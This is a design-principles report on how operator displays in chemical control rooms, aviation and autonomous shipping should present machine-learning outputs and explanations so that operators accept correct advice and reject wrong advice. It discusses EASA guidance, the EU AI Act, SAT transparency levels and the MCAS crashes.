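# Explainable AI in Operator Displays for Safety-Critical Supervision: Design Principles

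## Operators, model outputs and the problem of relying on them correctly

Explainable AI is a branch of AI research that tries to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular result. In safety-critical supervision, those people are operators, such as pilots, ships' officers and control-room staff, who supervise a technical process in real time and can accept, reject or override what a system advises or does. Their displays increasingly include outputs from machine-learning models, such as a warning that a pump will fail, a diagnosis of a pressure drop or a recommended change of course. Some of these outputs are wrong, so designers need to present them, with whatever explanation helps, in a way that leads operators to accept the correct ones and reject the rest.

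Human-factors researchers call the operator's work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, define it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Model outputs mostly affect monitoring and diagnosis, though mistakes in these tasks usually become visible only when the operator intervenes.

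### One shift in a control room

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 volunteers in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant and programmed faults that give a fair picture of a bad shift. Most of the volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering, so the study is a better guide to the task than to how experienced operators perform it. The plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The operator's screens cover six sections, from the methanol tank through the reactor to the absorber, where water absorbs the formaldehyde. For long stretches, automatic controllers keep pressures and temperatures in range while the operator watches.

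In a simulated plant, nitrogen flows into a methanol tank to keep the pressure up while a pump draws methanol out. When the low-pressure alarm sounds, the operator has at least two faults to consider, and they need different remedies. If the pressure controller has failed, the operator switches the nitrogen valve to manual and sets the inflow by hand. If the main nitrogen supply has failed, the operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and regulate the pump carefully in the meantime. A wrong guess delays the remedy while the pressure keeps dropping. Air gets into the tank, then the plant shuts down, and in the simulation's worst outcome the tank implodes.

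Another programmed fault is a loss of cooling that only a colleague out in the plant can repair. The control-room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while alarms flood the screen.

A conventional alarm compares one measurement with a fixed limit. A learned model can compare many measurements with their normal joint pattern, so it may detect a failing nitrogen supply before the tank pressure crosses any limit, and it can attach a diagnosis. Suppliers already sell software of this kind. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a company announcement from September 2026, describes software that learns the normal relations among thousands of process variables and flags departures before conventional alarms fire. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*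 (2026) covers a similar product line from a large supplier of control systems to the power and water industries. These are the sellers' descriptions, which show that such outputs are reaching control rooms but don't show how often the outputs are right.

### Why the operator stays responsible

Some suppliers are moving towards AI that can act on a fault, for example by opening a valve, as well as diagnose it. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announces a product for the petrochemical company Borouge International. For systems that only advise, the allocation of authority is clear. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications by level in its guidance on machine learning. At Level 1, the system helps the end user gather information, analyse it or choose among options. The end user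 keeps full authority, which EASA defines as the ability to decide without the other party's approval. The human's authority becomes partial only from Level 2B upwards, and limited at later levels.

This has practical grounds too. Montmain (2005), in *Man-machine supervision*, describes many of the control-room operator's tasks as highly dependent on context and therefore hard to automate. For example, an operator may know that a maintenance crew has just isolated a nitrogen line, even though no instrument records it. A person can also be legally responsible for the system. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) notes that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort in their buildings and have to explain failures to tenants or regulators.

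Making operators formally responsible for a decision does not make them an effective safeguard if they cannot judge the advice behind it in the time available. Amazu and colleagues describe a familiar problem in which automation runs the plant for hours, the operator loses touch with it, and an alarm then makes the operator critical within moments. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

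### Two readers of an explanation

Much of explainable AI was developed for people who build models. An engineer debugging a fault detector can spend days working out which inputs drive its outputs across thousands of cases, whether it relies on a spurious pattern in the training data, and what to change. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026), for example, compares two explanation methods on a fault detector for a complex chemical process. It concentrates on ambiguous results and examines whether the explanations are plausible given the physics of each fault.

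An operator watching tank pressure fall has minutes at best to judge whether a diagnosis is right and decide what to do. Suppose the aid reports a failed nitrogen supply. A ranked chart of forty input weights would be of little use, but a line reading "nitrogen valve open, no nitrogen flow" would help a good deal, because the operator can confirm both facts on the plant display and both point to the supply rather than the controller.

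*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between audiences. Developers use explanations to debug, modify and improve a model, while pilots and other expert operators need detailed information specific to their sector. The survey separates these operators from lay users, who need simple explanations. According to Electronics Era's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in safety critical systems*, EASA officially distinguishes operational explainability, for the end user, from development explainability, for the software developer.

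Designers can easily make the mistake of giving operators explanations built for developers, because the developers' tools already exist. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of worker-facing industrial systems, finds that the standard methods score the importance of each input, and that data scientists can interpret these scores but factory-floor operators can rarely act on them. In its example of a fatigue monitor, the analysis identified the angular velocity of a chest sensor and the worker's maximum heart rate as the strongest predictors, and a dashboard presents physiological signs and a running fatigue score. Even if all of this is correct, a shift supervisor could not tell from it whether to send someone on a break.

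### Trust, reliance and their failures

The terms for what goes wrong between operators and automation predate current models. In their 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, or overreliance on automation, from disuse, its neglect or underuse. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

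Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) drew the distinction that later literature uses most, between trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always match trust because workload, self-confidence and time pressure also affect what people do. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. It seems just as likely that a busy operator will accept a diagnosis without much trusting it, because there is not enough time to check it.

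*Overtrust* is trusting a system more than its performance warrants, while *overreliance* is accepting its wrong outputs, whether from overtrust or from a lack of checking. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

*Disuse* is the opposite error, in which operators reject or ignore correct outputs. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse most often to false alarms, and to designers who overlook how rare the fault is when they set the alarm's sensitivity. If a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, a detector that catches nearly every fault and gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks will produce about ten false alarms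 for each true one. Operators who learn to ignore such a detector are responding sensibly to their experience, but they will also ignore the true alarms.

*Automation bias* is narrower than overreliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's outputs even when contradictory evidence is available. If the nitrogen flow reading is normal and the operator accepts "supply failure" anyway, that is automation bias, which display design can help reduce. If the flow sensor has failed and nothing on the screen contradicts the diagnosis, accepting it may be an honest mistake, and preventing it requires another sensor.

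*Situation awareness* is the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Operators check a model's output against this understanding. An operator who has lost track of the plant's state cannot spot a wrong diagnosis, however sceptical they are.

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability. From here on, this report uses the word in its machine-learning sense, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. When a calibrated model marks outputs as 90% confident, they are right nine times in ten. Lee and See's term *resolution* describes how finely a person's trust separates situations in which the automation does well from those in which it does badly. An operator whose trust hardly changes between the two has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust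 is about right.

### Four outcomes of advice

An output is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it. An invented example puts numbers on the four combinations. A fault-diagnosis aid in a process plant gives 200 recommendations a month, of which 170 are right and 30 are wrong. Suppose the operators on duty, also invented, respond like this:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
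|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 153 | 17 (disuse) | 170 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 18 (overreliance) | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 171 | 29 | 200 |

The *hit rate* is the share of right recommendations that operators accept, here 153 of 170, or 90%. The *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that they reject, here 12 of 30, or 40%.

Both rates are necessary because operators who accept every diagnosis have a hit rate of 100% but a correct rejection rate of zero. They also make the right decision 170 times out of 200, more often than the operators in the table, who do so 165 times. A plant that counted only correct decisions would therefore want its operators to accept every diagnosis, which makes sense only if the two kinds of error are equally serious. They seldom are, since rejecting a correct diagnosis may mean half an hour of needless checks, while accepting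 a wrong one may leave the real fault uncorrected.

Telling operators how accurate the aid is on average does not help much either. An operator who correctly believes that it is right 85% of the time still does not know which 30 of 200 recommendations to reject.

Now suppose the plant tries two new displays. With the first, operators accept 165 of the right recommendations and 27 of the wrong ones. Acceptance rises from 171 to 192, and a questionnaire would probably find that trust had risen too. The hit rate is 97%, but the correct rejection rate has collapsed to 10%. With the second display, operators still accept 153 right recommendations and now reject 21 of the wrong ones. Acceptance falls to 162, the hit rate stays at 90% and the correct rejection rate climbs to 70%. The first display has mostly made people readier to say yes. The second has made them better at telling good advice from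 bad. (Researchers separate the two effects with measures called bias and sensitivity.)

The test for every design choice that follows is therefore whether the display helps operators tell right outputs from wrong ones in the time they have. Higher trust or acceptance does not count in a display's favour. An explanation that let operators catch 27 of the 30 wrong recommendations after ten minutes' study would not help someone whose tank will shut the plant down in five.

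Trust still affects whether operators use an aid at all. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* argues that an operator who distrusts a system will disable it, and that a disabled system delivers nothing however well it scored in evaluation. Kong and colleagues likewise list building and restoring trust among the core benefits of explainable interfaces. The hit rate already captures this benefit, since an aid that nobody uses has a hit rate of zero and fails the test. The test does not reward trust that rises equally for right and wrong outputs, because a display that raises trust in this way can please its users and make the plant less safe.

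Guidance on helping operators rely on model outputs correctly comes from three sources. Explainable AI research supplies methods for extracting reasons from models. Human-factors research on automation, which is decades older, supplies most of what is known about how operators respond to advice. Regulators supply the requirements, which are still changing. In June 2026, EASA opened a third issue of its AI guidance for comment, extending it to advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

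## Establishing what must be explained, to whom and under which rules

Explanations cost reading time, so a designer should first find out which outputs need one. The designer can do this without knowing anything about the model's internals, by sitting down with the people who run the process and recording five things for every output:

1. The output, in the words the operator will see.
2. The decision it feeds, and who makes that decision.
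3. The time between the output's appearance and the moment when the decision stops making a difference.
4. The cost of accepting the output when it is wrong, and of rejecting it when it is right.
5. What the operator can check without relying on the model.

A diagnosis and its recommended remedy need separate entries in the list of outputs, even if they come from the same model. An operator can accept "main nitrogen supply has failed" and still reject "switch to the backup supply", for instance because the backup is down for maintenance. An output that doesn't inform any decision probably doesn't belong on the operator's display. Van de Merwe noted in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023) that insight into a system's reasoning has limited effect if the operator has no means of control.

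The operator must read the explanation, check the diagnosis and act in the time available. Suppose falling tank pressure will shut the plant down in five minutes and the backup nitrogen takes three minutes to start. The operator then has two minutes to read the explanation and judge the diagnosis.

To assess the consequences of operator failures, designers can borrow from safety analysis. *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, 2019) breaks the operator's part in avoiding collisions into tasks and then identifies how people could fail at each one. When a model gives the operator advice, the two failures to assess are overreliance and disuse.

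The operator's ability to check the model's output matters most for the explanation, and designers can easily overestimate it. If a model diagnoses a failed nitrogen supply from a broken flow sensor, an operator who checks the same sensor will confirm the wrong diagnosis. A separate pressure gauge on the supply line would be a better check. Without independent evidence, an explanation can still describe the model's reasoning, but the operator cannot test it.

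One output may also have several readers. The operator needs to know whether a pump will last the shift, while the maintenance engineer needs to know which bearing to order. If both get the same screen, one of them will have to search it for the information they need.

Human-factors specialists call the general method task analysis. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from a European research project on aviation, offers a version for people without human-factors training. It uses hierarchical task analysis, which splits a job into goals and subtasks, to examine the existing work, divide it between human and machine, and then assess the risks of that division. Regulators are likely to ask for the results anyway, since EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask every applicant which decision or action a system may influence and what people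 should not use it for.

### From task analysis to display: avoiding collisions at sea

Research on autonomous ships shows how to turn a task analysis into a display. The system steers a ship clear of others by itself, while a supervisor, perhaps in a control centre on shore, watches and takes over if necessary. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues set out to decide what that supervisor should see.

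Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, starts from a cognitive task analysis, which records the goals, decisions and information behind a job as well as its visible steps. The analysis draws on the international collision regulations and on observations of and interviews with 11 navigators at work. It moves from goals to decisions, then to tasks, then to information. One chain might start with the goal of avoiding a collision, for which the navigator has to decide whether to give way. That decision requires classifying the encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking, which in turn requires the other ship's bearing, course and type.

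Such an analysis produces a long list of information the system should be able to disclose, but it doesn't determine how much to show at once, or when. Van de Merwe and colleagues expected that showing everything would overload the supervisor and that showing a single item would leave too much out. They therefore sorted the list by the stages of a simple model of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. They put the decision first and worked backwards, because they reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and only then how it arrived at its plan.

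The decision view is a radar screen showing the ship's planned track for the next three six-minute steps, the letters GW for "give way", and the current and next actions. In the example, the system is about to turn the ship 12 degrees to starboard. The analysis view adds the ship on a collision course in red, another relevant ship in orange, the encounter type, the room to manoeuvre and the factors behind the choice of safe speed. The input view adds an identifier and a first classification for every detected ship, and the sensors' status.

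Working this way lets a designer check which decision each symbol serves and delete any that serve none. The list does not determine the form, however. For the same kind of system, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* describes layers built from labels, diagrams and simulations.

Van de Merwe and colleagues checked their screens with two licensed navigators, who looked at five traffic situations and said aloud what they thought the system would do. This kind of check can reveal confusing symbols, but it can't show that supervisors catch more errors. The group examined that question later in an experiment with 34 navigators.

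Putting the decision first is a reasonable default, but an error that invalidates the whole plan may be easiest to see in the view that opens last. If the system has failed to detect a small boat, for example, its planned track may look sensible. The supervisor would have the best chance of noticing the error in the input view, where a radar echo without an identifier stands out. Designers can correct for this by using the list of consequences to identify the most dangerous error and putting the evidence that would expose it in the opening view, even if that evidence is raw input.

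### When air traffic controllers want explanations

A task analysis identifies the information a decision requires, but operators may still not want explanations from the system. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) cite two earlier studies in which air traffic controllers (ATCOs) preferred a display without explanations. They suspect that researchers had designed the explanations by intuition, without first asking controllers what they would use explanations for.

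Eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries, with an average of 7.8 years' experience, each spent two to three and a half hours in a video session. The researchers asked them to imagine a busy sector in which an AI detects a conflict between aircraft and proposes turning one and changing the altitude of another. The controllers then considered 11 goals they might have, such as making sure the advice was safe or writing a report afterwards, and said whether each would require an explanation.

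All eight wanted an explanation to help them write a report, and seven wanted one to justify the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted to know why the AI had treated two similar conflicts differently, and six wanted explanations to learn from its advice. Only half wanted one when they disagreed with the advice. When the advice matched their own assessment, seven did not need an explanation, and the eighth wanted it available on demand.

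Demand was therefore highest for reports and communication with supervisors, which these controllers ranked last among the goals. They ranked safety first, although the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. A designer who set priorities by counting requests would build a good tool for generating reports. That tool would be useful (and would depend on data recording, which EASA covers in a separate objective, EXP-09), but it would not help a controller who has a minute to accept or reject a turn.

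For live traffic, the controllers asked for short keyword messages and control over when they appear. One proposed a "Why?" button that would show text or highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar. Another said an explanation could completely change their decision, particularly if the AI had spotted something they had missed.

The study acknowledges that it is preliminary. Eight people reacted to an imaginary system giving one kind of advice, and what people say they want may differ from what helps them catch a bad recommendation. The answers about agreement need particular care. If a controller forms a plan and then sees the AI propose the same one, two partly independent judgements match, and skipping the explanation seems sensible. If the advice appears together with the conflict alert, the controller may never have formed a plan, and may be doing little more than accepting the AI's.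 Designers should find out whether controllers form their own plans before seeing the advice, and only then decide whether to remove the explanation.

### How EASA ties explanation to authority

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) turns these concerns into objectives for developers. It anticipates binding rules but does not impose any.

For EASA, the need for explanation depends on how the work is divided between the human and the system. A Level 1A system augments what people perceive, for example by improving a pilot's display of nearby traffic. EASA sees no need for new kinds of explanation there, because the pilot's work stays the same. A Level 1B system helps with decisions, for example by proposing the best airport for a diversion, and the pilot needs an explanation to decide whether to follow it. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes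 a forthcoming system of roughly this type, FOR-DEC AI, which is meant to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty.

At Level 2, the system can also select and carry out actions while the human oversees it. In the cooperative form, Level 2A, it follows a fixed division of tasks and gives the human feedback on its actions. In the collaborative form, Level 2B, the human and the system adjust the division as they go, so explanations become part of a negotiation. At Level 3A, nobody oversees the system continuously, and the explanation has to help a person decide whether to override it. Level 3B has no end user, so nobody needs an explanation during operation.

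The exemption for Level 1A fits process plants badly. A machine-learning model's warning that a pump is failing only informs the operator, so a supplier could easily class it as Level 1A. But unlike a conventional alarm, it may appear while every reading is still within limits, leaving the operator with no obvious place to look. This changes the operator's work, so by EASA's own reasoning the warning needs an explanation.

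From Level 1B upwards, ten objectives cover what the operator should receive:

| Objective | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Characterise the need for explanation of each output that matters to a task |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the operator can judge whether the decision or action is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Set the level of detail by the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and their general trust in the system |
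| EXP-14 | Let operators adjust the level of detail, if the display allows customisation |
| EXP-15 | Define when explanations become available, given the urgency, the operator's needs and the effect on operations |
| EXP-16 | Provide an explanation, or more detail, on request |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid |
| EXP-18 | Train operators in what to do when monitors of the operating domain or of the model's confidence report a problem |
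| EXP-19 | Inform operators of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act |

EXP-12 is the most useful of these for a designer because it defines relevance by what the operator can do with the explanation. A chart of input weights would usually not meet this standard. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the circumstances it considered, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data, among other things. For the nitrogen diagnosis, the source of the data may matter most, because an operator who sees that the diagnosis rests on a single flow sensor knows what to check.

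The guidance on timing is less consistent. EASA wants an AI system to tell the crew before it lowers the undercarriage, because doing so affects the aircraft's performance. It sees no need for or benefit from real-time explanations in time-critical situations, yet under EXP-13 it recommends concise explanations for them. Delaying the explanation makes sense if the system has already acted and the operator can do nothing about it. An operator who still has to accept or reject a diagnosis needs at least one line of evidence, however urgent the situation.

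EXP-17 is a single sentence with no suggested way to comply, although an explanation that misreports why the model produced its output could mislead an operator more than no explanation would.

EXP-18 and EXP-19 concern the *operating domain*, the range of conditions for which the model was designed and tested. A fault detector trained on summer data may be outside its operating domain during a hard frost. EASA rightly asks for procedures as well as a message, because an operator who sees "outside operating domain" has to know whether to check the diagnosis more carefully or ignore it.

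### Should operators who trust the system get less detail?

In EXP-13, EASA suggests that an operator who trusts the system might accept a less detailed explanation, while one with low trust might ask for more detail in order to build trust. This is plausible as a description of what people ask for, but using it as a design rule would give less evidence to the operators most likely to accept a wrong output.

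In the invented plant, operators accept 18 of 30 wrong recommendations. Suppose the display adapts to how rarely they reject anything by dropping the line "nitrogen valve open, no nitrogen flow". The next time the aid confuses a failed controller with a failed supply, the screen no longer shows the reading that would have contradicted the diagnosis. If the plant recovers anyway, or if nobody traces the delay to the diagnosis, the operators go on trusting the aid too much and rejecting little, so the display keeps omitting the line.

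The case for EASA's position on trust rests on expertise and urgency, which EASA already lists as separate factors. Some operators trust a system because they have seen it perform well for years, and their expertise lets them check a familiar diagnosis from very little information. Long explanations also take operators' time away from the process, which justifies shortening them when the situation is urgent. Including trust as a further factor adds only the possibility that the trust is misplaced.

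The controllers' answers don't support a simple link between low trust and a wish for detail either. When Fennedy and colleagues asked about advice from a system that the controllers doubted, five of the eight considered explanations unnecessary, and one reason was that a sceptic would not believe them anyway. One controller thought a sceptic might need more detail to be won over. Eight people are too few to refute EASA's suggestion, but EASA cites no experiment for it in that passage.

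It would be safer to base the minimum amount of evidence displayed on how serious an error would be and how the model has performed on similar cases. Operators could still open or close further detail, as EXP-14 allows, but they should not be able to hide the one or two facts that would reveal a dangerous mistake.

### Aviation rules in preparation

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The draft applies to AI that either helps a person or cooperates with one, and deals with human factors and ethical questions as well as with how developers assure the system. Comments closed in March 2026, and on 10 September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses.

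A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), but in September Ryan still described it as a future step. EASA's proposed third issue of the concept paper adds guidance on reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Developers who design to EXP-10 to EXP-19 today should expect the wording, and possibly the numbering, to change, but they will need the list of outputs and decisions in any case.

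### What the EU AI Act asks of displays

EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Articles 13 and 14. These articles don't apply directly to aircraft, which have their own safety legislation, but EASA has to take them into account. They apply directly to some other supervised systems, such as AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A formaldehyde plant is not among these systems, so its diagnosis aid would count as high-risk only by another route, for example as a safety component of a regulated product.

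Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks and the measures for human oversight. Where the system can provide information that helps explain its outputs, the instructions must cover that too. Much of this can go in a manual, but an operator will not open a manual in the middle of an alarm, so the designer has to decide which limitations should also appear on the screen.

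Article 14 is about oversight, and explicitly includes the human-machine interface. The people overseeing the system have to be able to:

- understand its capabilities and limitations, and notice anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its outputs, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its outputs correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt

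The Act uses "automation bias" more broadly than human-factors research usually does, to cover any automatic reliance or overreliance, whether or not contradictory evidence is available. Its remedy is modest, and a supplier might try to meet it with a permanent banner warning that the AI makes mistakes. A display that puts the contradictory reading next to the diagnosis would serve the article's purpose much better, because operators would soon stop reading the banner, and even an attentive reader would not learn from it which outputs to reject.

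These duties will apply later than the Act originally provided. The EU Council gave final approval to a package of changes in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Control-room software often stays in service for many years, so a system bought now may well have to meet the requirements later, particularly if the supplier changes its design substantially.

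### Medical devices and nuclear plants

US law on medical software includes a condition similar to EXP-12. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. This is stricter than transparency, because the clinician must be able to reach a judgement without the model. For regulated devices, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint principles on transparency in 2024. Under these principles, developers should work out who needs information, why, what it should contain, and where and when to provide it.

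In its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects applicants to derive a control room's alarms, displays and controls from a task analysis. The document predates current machine-learning models, but applicants can apply the same process to a neural network's diagnosis as to a pressure gauge. The medical condition would usefully add a check on whether operators can still reach a judgement without the diagnosis once it is on the screen.

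### Four outputs from one plant

The completed list for the formaldehyde plant might begin like this. The entries are invented, except for the 18 minutes without cooling, which come from the simulation by Amazu and colleagues.

| Output | Decision and time | Cost if wrong and accepted | Cost if right and rejected | Independent check | What the display needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Main nitrogen supply has failed" | Start the backup or control the valve by hand; 2 minutes | Real fault continues, pressure keeps falling | Same | Supply-line pressure gauge | Readings that separate a supply fault from a controller fault, with their sensors |
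| "Methanol pump likely to fail within two weeks" | Schedule a repair; days | Needless repair | Unplanned shutdown | Inspection by a technician | Vibration trend against normal; details on request for maintenance |
| "Reduce reactor feed" during loss of cooling | Reduce or hold; part of 18 minutes | Lost production | Reactor overheats | Reactor temperature, colleague at the cooling unit | Expected temperature with and without the reduction |
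| "Opening nitrogen valve further in 30 seconds" | Allow or veto; 30 seconds | Tank pressure too high | Tank pressure too low | Tank pressure gauge | Action, reason, countdown and veto button |

The pump warning can include a long explanation because the operator, or more likely the maintenance engineer, has days to read it. The nitrogen diagnosis has room for perhaps two readings, so the designer has to choose the ones that distinguish the likely faults. A reading of low tank pressure would be accurate but wouldn't help, since both faults produce it.

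During a flood of alarms, an operator may be looking at another screen when the 30-second veto period for the announced valve action begins, and the valve will have moved by the time they have read the reason. No explanation can solve this problem, but the designer could allow more time, limit how far the system may open the valve, or make the action easy to reverse. If none of these is possible, the veto button makes the operator responsible for an action they cannot realistically stop.

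## Deciding how much of the system's reasoning to show

After identifying which outputs need an explanation, a designer has to decide how much of the system's reasoning to show. Human-factors researchers use *transparency* to mean how much a display shows of what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. Engineers in fields such as remote control use the same word for technology that works so smoothly that people forget it is there. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls the first meaning "seeing-into" and the second "seeing-through", and sorts the possible designs for nuclear plants into three kinds of box.

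A black box shows the operator only its inputs and outputs. A glass box works in a way the operator can fully understand. A translucent box is too complex to follow, so it gives the operator a simplified rationale. A deep neural network can be translucent at best, because no operator could trace a diagnosis through millions of numerical weights.

### MCAS and automation designed to go unnoticed

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the harm that hidden automation can do. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old airframe and had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply during take-off and risk a stall. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like earlier 737s, partly because training pilots on a new type is expensive, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that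 the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. It did this while the pilots were flying by hand, without notifying them.

Boeing chose to hide MCAS. According to Skraaning and colleagues, it considered a warning light for MCAS failure but later merged this into another system's failure indicator. It also left MCAS out of the crew's operations manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Minutes of a Boeing meeting record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact".

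On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, faulty sensors triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, even though nothing was wrong with the climb. The crews struggled against the system, and their displays did not show what it was doing or why. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that designers should always show what automation is doing. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and a driver mid-skid couldn't use an explanation. Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots could ignore MCAS just as safely, but they had to intervene when its sensor failed.

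Designers can therefore ask, for each automatic function, what the operator would have to do if the function acted on a false reading. If the operator would have to do anything, the display should show that the function is acting and which reading triggered it. A hypothetical message such as "MCAS trimming nose down: left angle sensor high" would have shown the crews what was moving the stabiliser and which sensor to doubt, although they might not have taken it in among the other warnings.

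### The three levels of the SAT model

The best-known scheme for deciding what to show is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, traces it partly to a theory that divides situation awareness into perception, understanding and projection. SAT has a level of information for each, and every level includes the ones below it. An invented screen for the failing nitrogen supply might look like this:

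| SAT level | What it adds | Text on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing or proposing, and its goal | "Main nitrogen supply has failed. Start backup to keep the tank above its low-pressure limit." |
| 2 | The reasons | "Nitrogen valve open, no nitrogen flow." |
| 3 | The expected results | "Backup started now: pressure stops falling in 3 minutes. No action: shutdown in 5 minutes." |

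Some designs also include the system's uncertainty in Level 3. The projection helps the operator choose what to do and lets them check the diagnosis afterwards. If the operator starts the backup and the pressure is still falling four minutes later, the diagnosis was probably wrong.

Skraaning and colleagues think it would be premature to accept SAT as a design framework. One reason is that designers apply it inconsistently. Displays meant to implement the same level contain different information, even when they come from the laboratory that developed the model. In some displays, information also appears at a different level from the one assigned to it in the display's own specification.

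The same information can reasonably be assigned to different SAT levels. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) used SAT to guide the design of displays that help people choose between two uninhabited vehicles. Their medium display, which they treat as roughly Level 2, has bars showing each vehicle's final score for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Their high display adds the arithmetic behind each score, such as the effect of traffic on travel time. They treat the arithmetic as roughly Level 3 because it concerns the projected effects of conditions on the route, but another designer could reasonably call it a reason and put it at Level 2.

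Skraaning and colleagues also find the experimental support for SAT weak. Performance improved in some studies, but not steadily from one level to the next. Workload mostly stayed the same, and the few effects on situation awareness were small. Bhaskara had drawn a similar conclusion from five early studies. In those studies, information about the system's reasoning generally improved performance, but further information sometimes made it worse.

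SAT is still a useful checklist, since an operator may well need to know what the system proposes, why, and what should happen next. The level numbers are much less useful. When Level 3 beats Level 2 in an experiment, one particular display has beaten another, so a designer who wants the same benefit has to look at what was on the two screens.

### What transparency does for awareness and workload

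*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is the broadest summary of the experiments. It covers 17 experiments in safety-critical settings, selected from 1,714 search results. More than half were military, 12 used students or other non-experts, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

The results depended on what participants had to do. When they accepted or rejected the system's proposals, more transparency tended to improve their decisions, and no study found a change in workload. When they supervised automation and stepped in if necessary, most results for awareness, workload and performance were also favourable. When they only watched, the results were mixed, and hardly any of these studies measured performance. Many of the experiments reported too few statistics for van de Merwe and colleagues to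 calculate an average effect, so their review doesn't estimate how large the benefit is.

More information on a screen rarely makes the work harder, probably because operators would otherwise have to work out the same things themselves and keep them in their heads. An operator who can see "valve open, no flow" doesn't have to open two other screens and remember the first reading while looking for the second.

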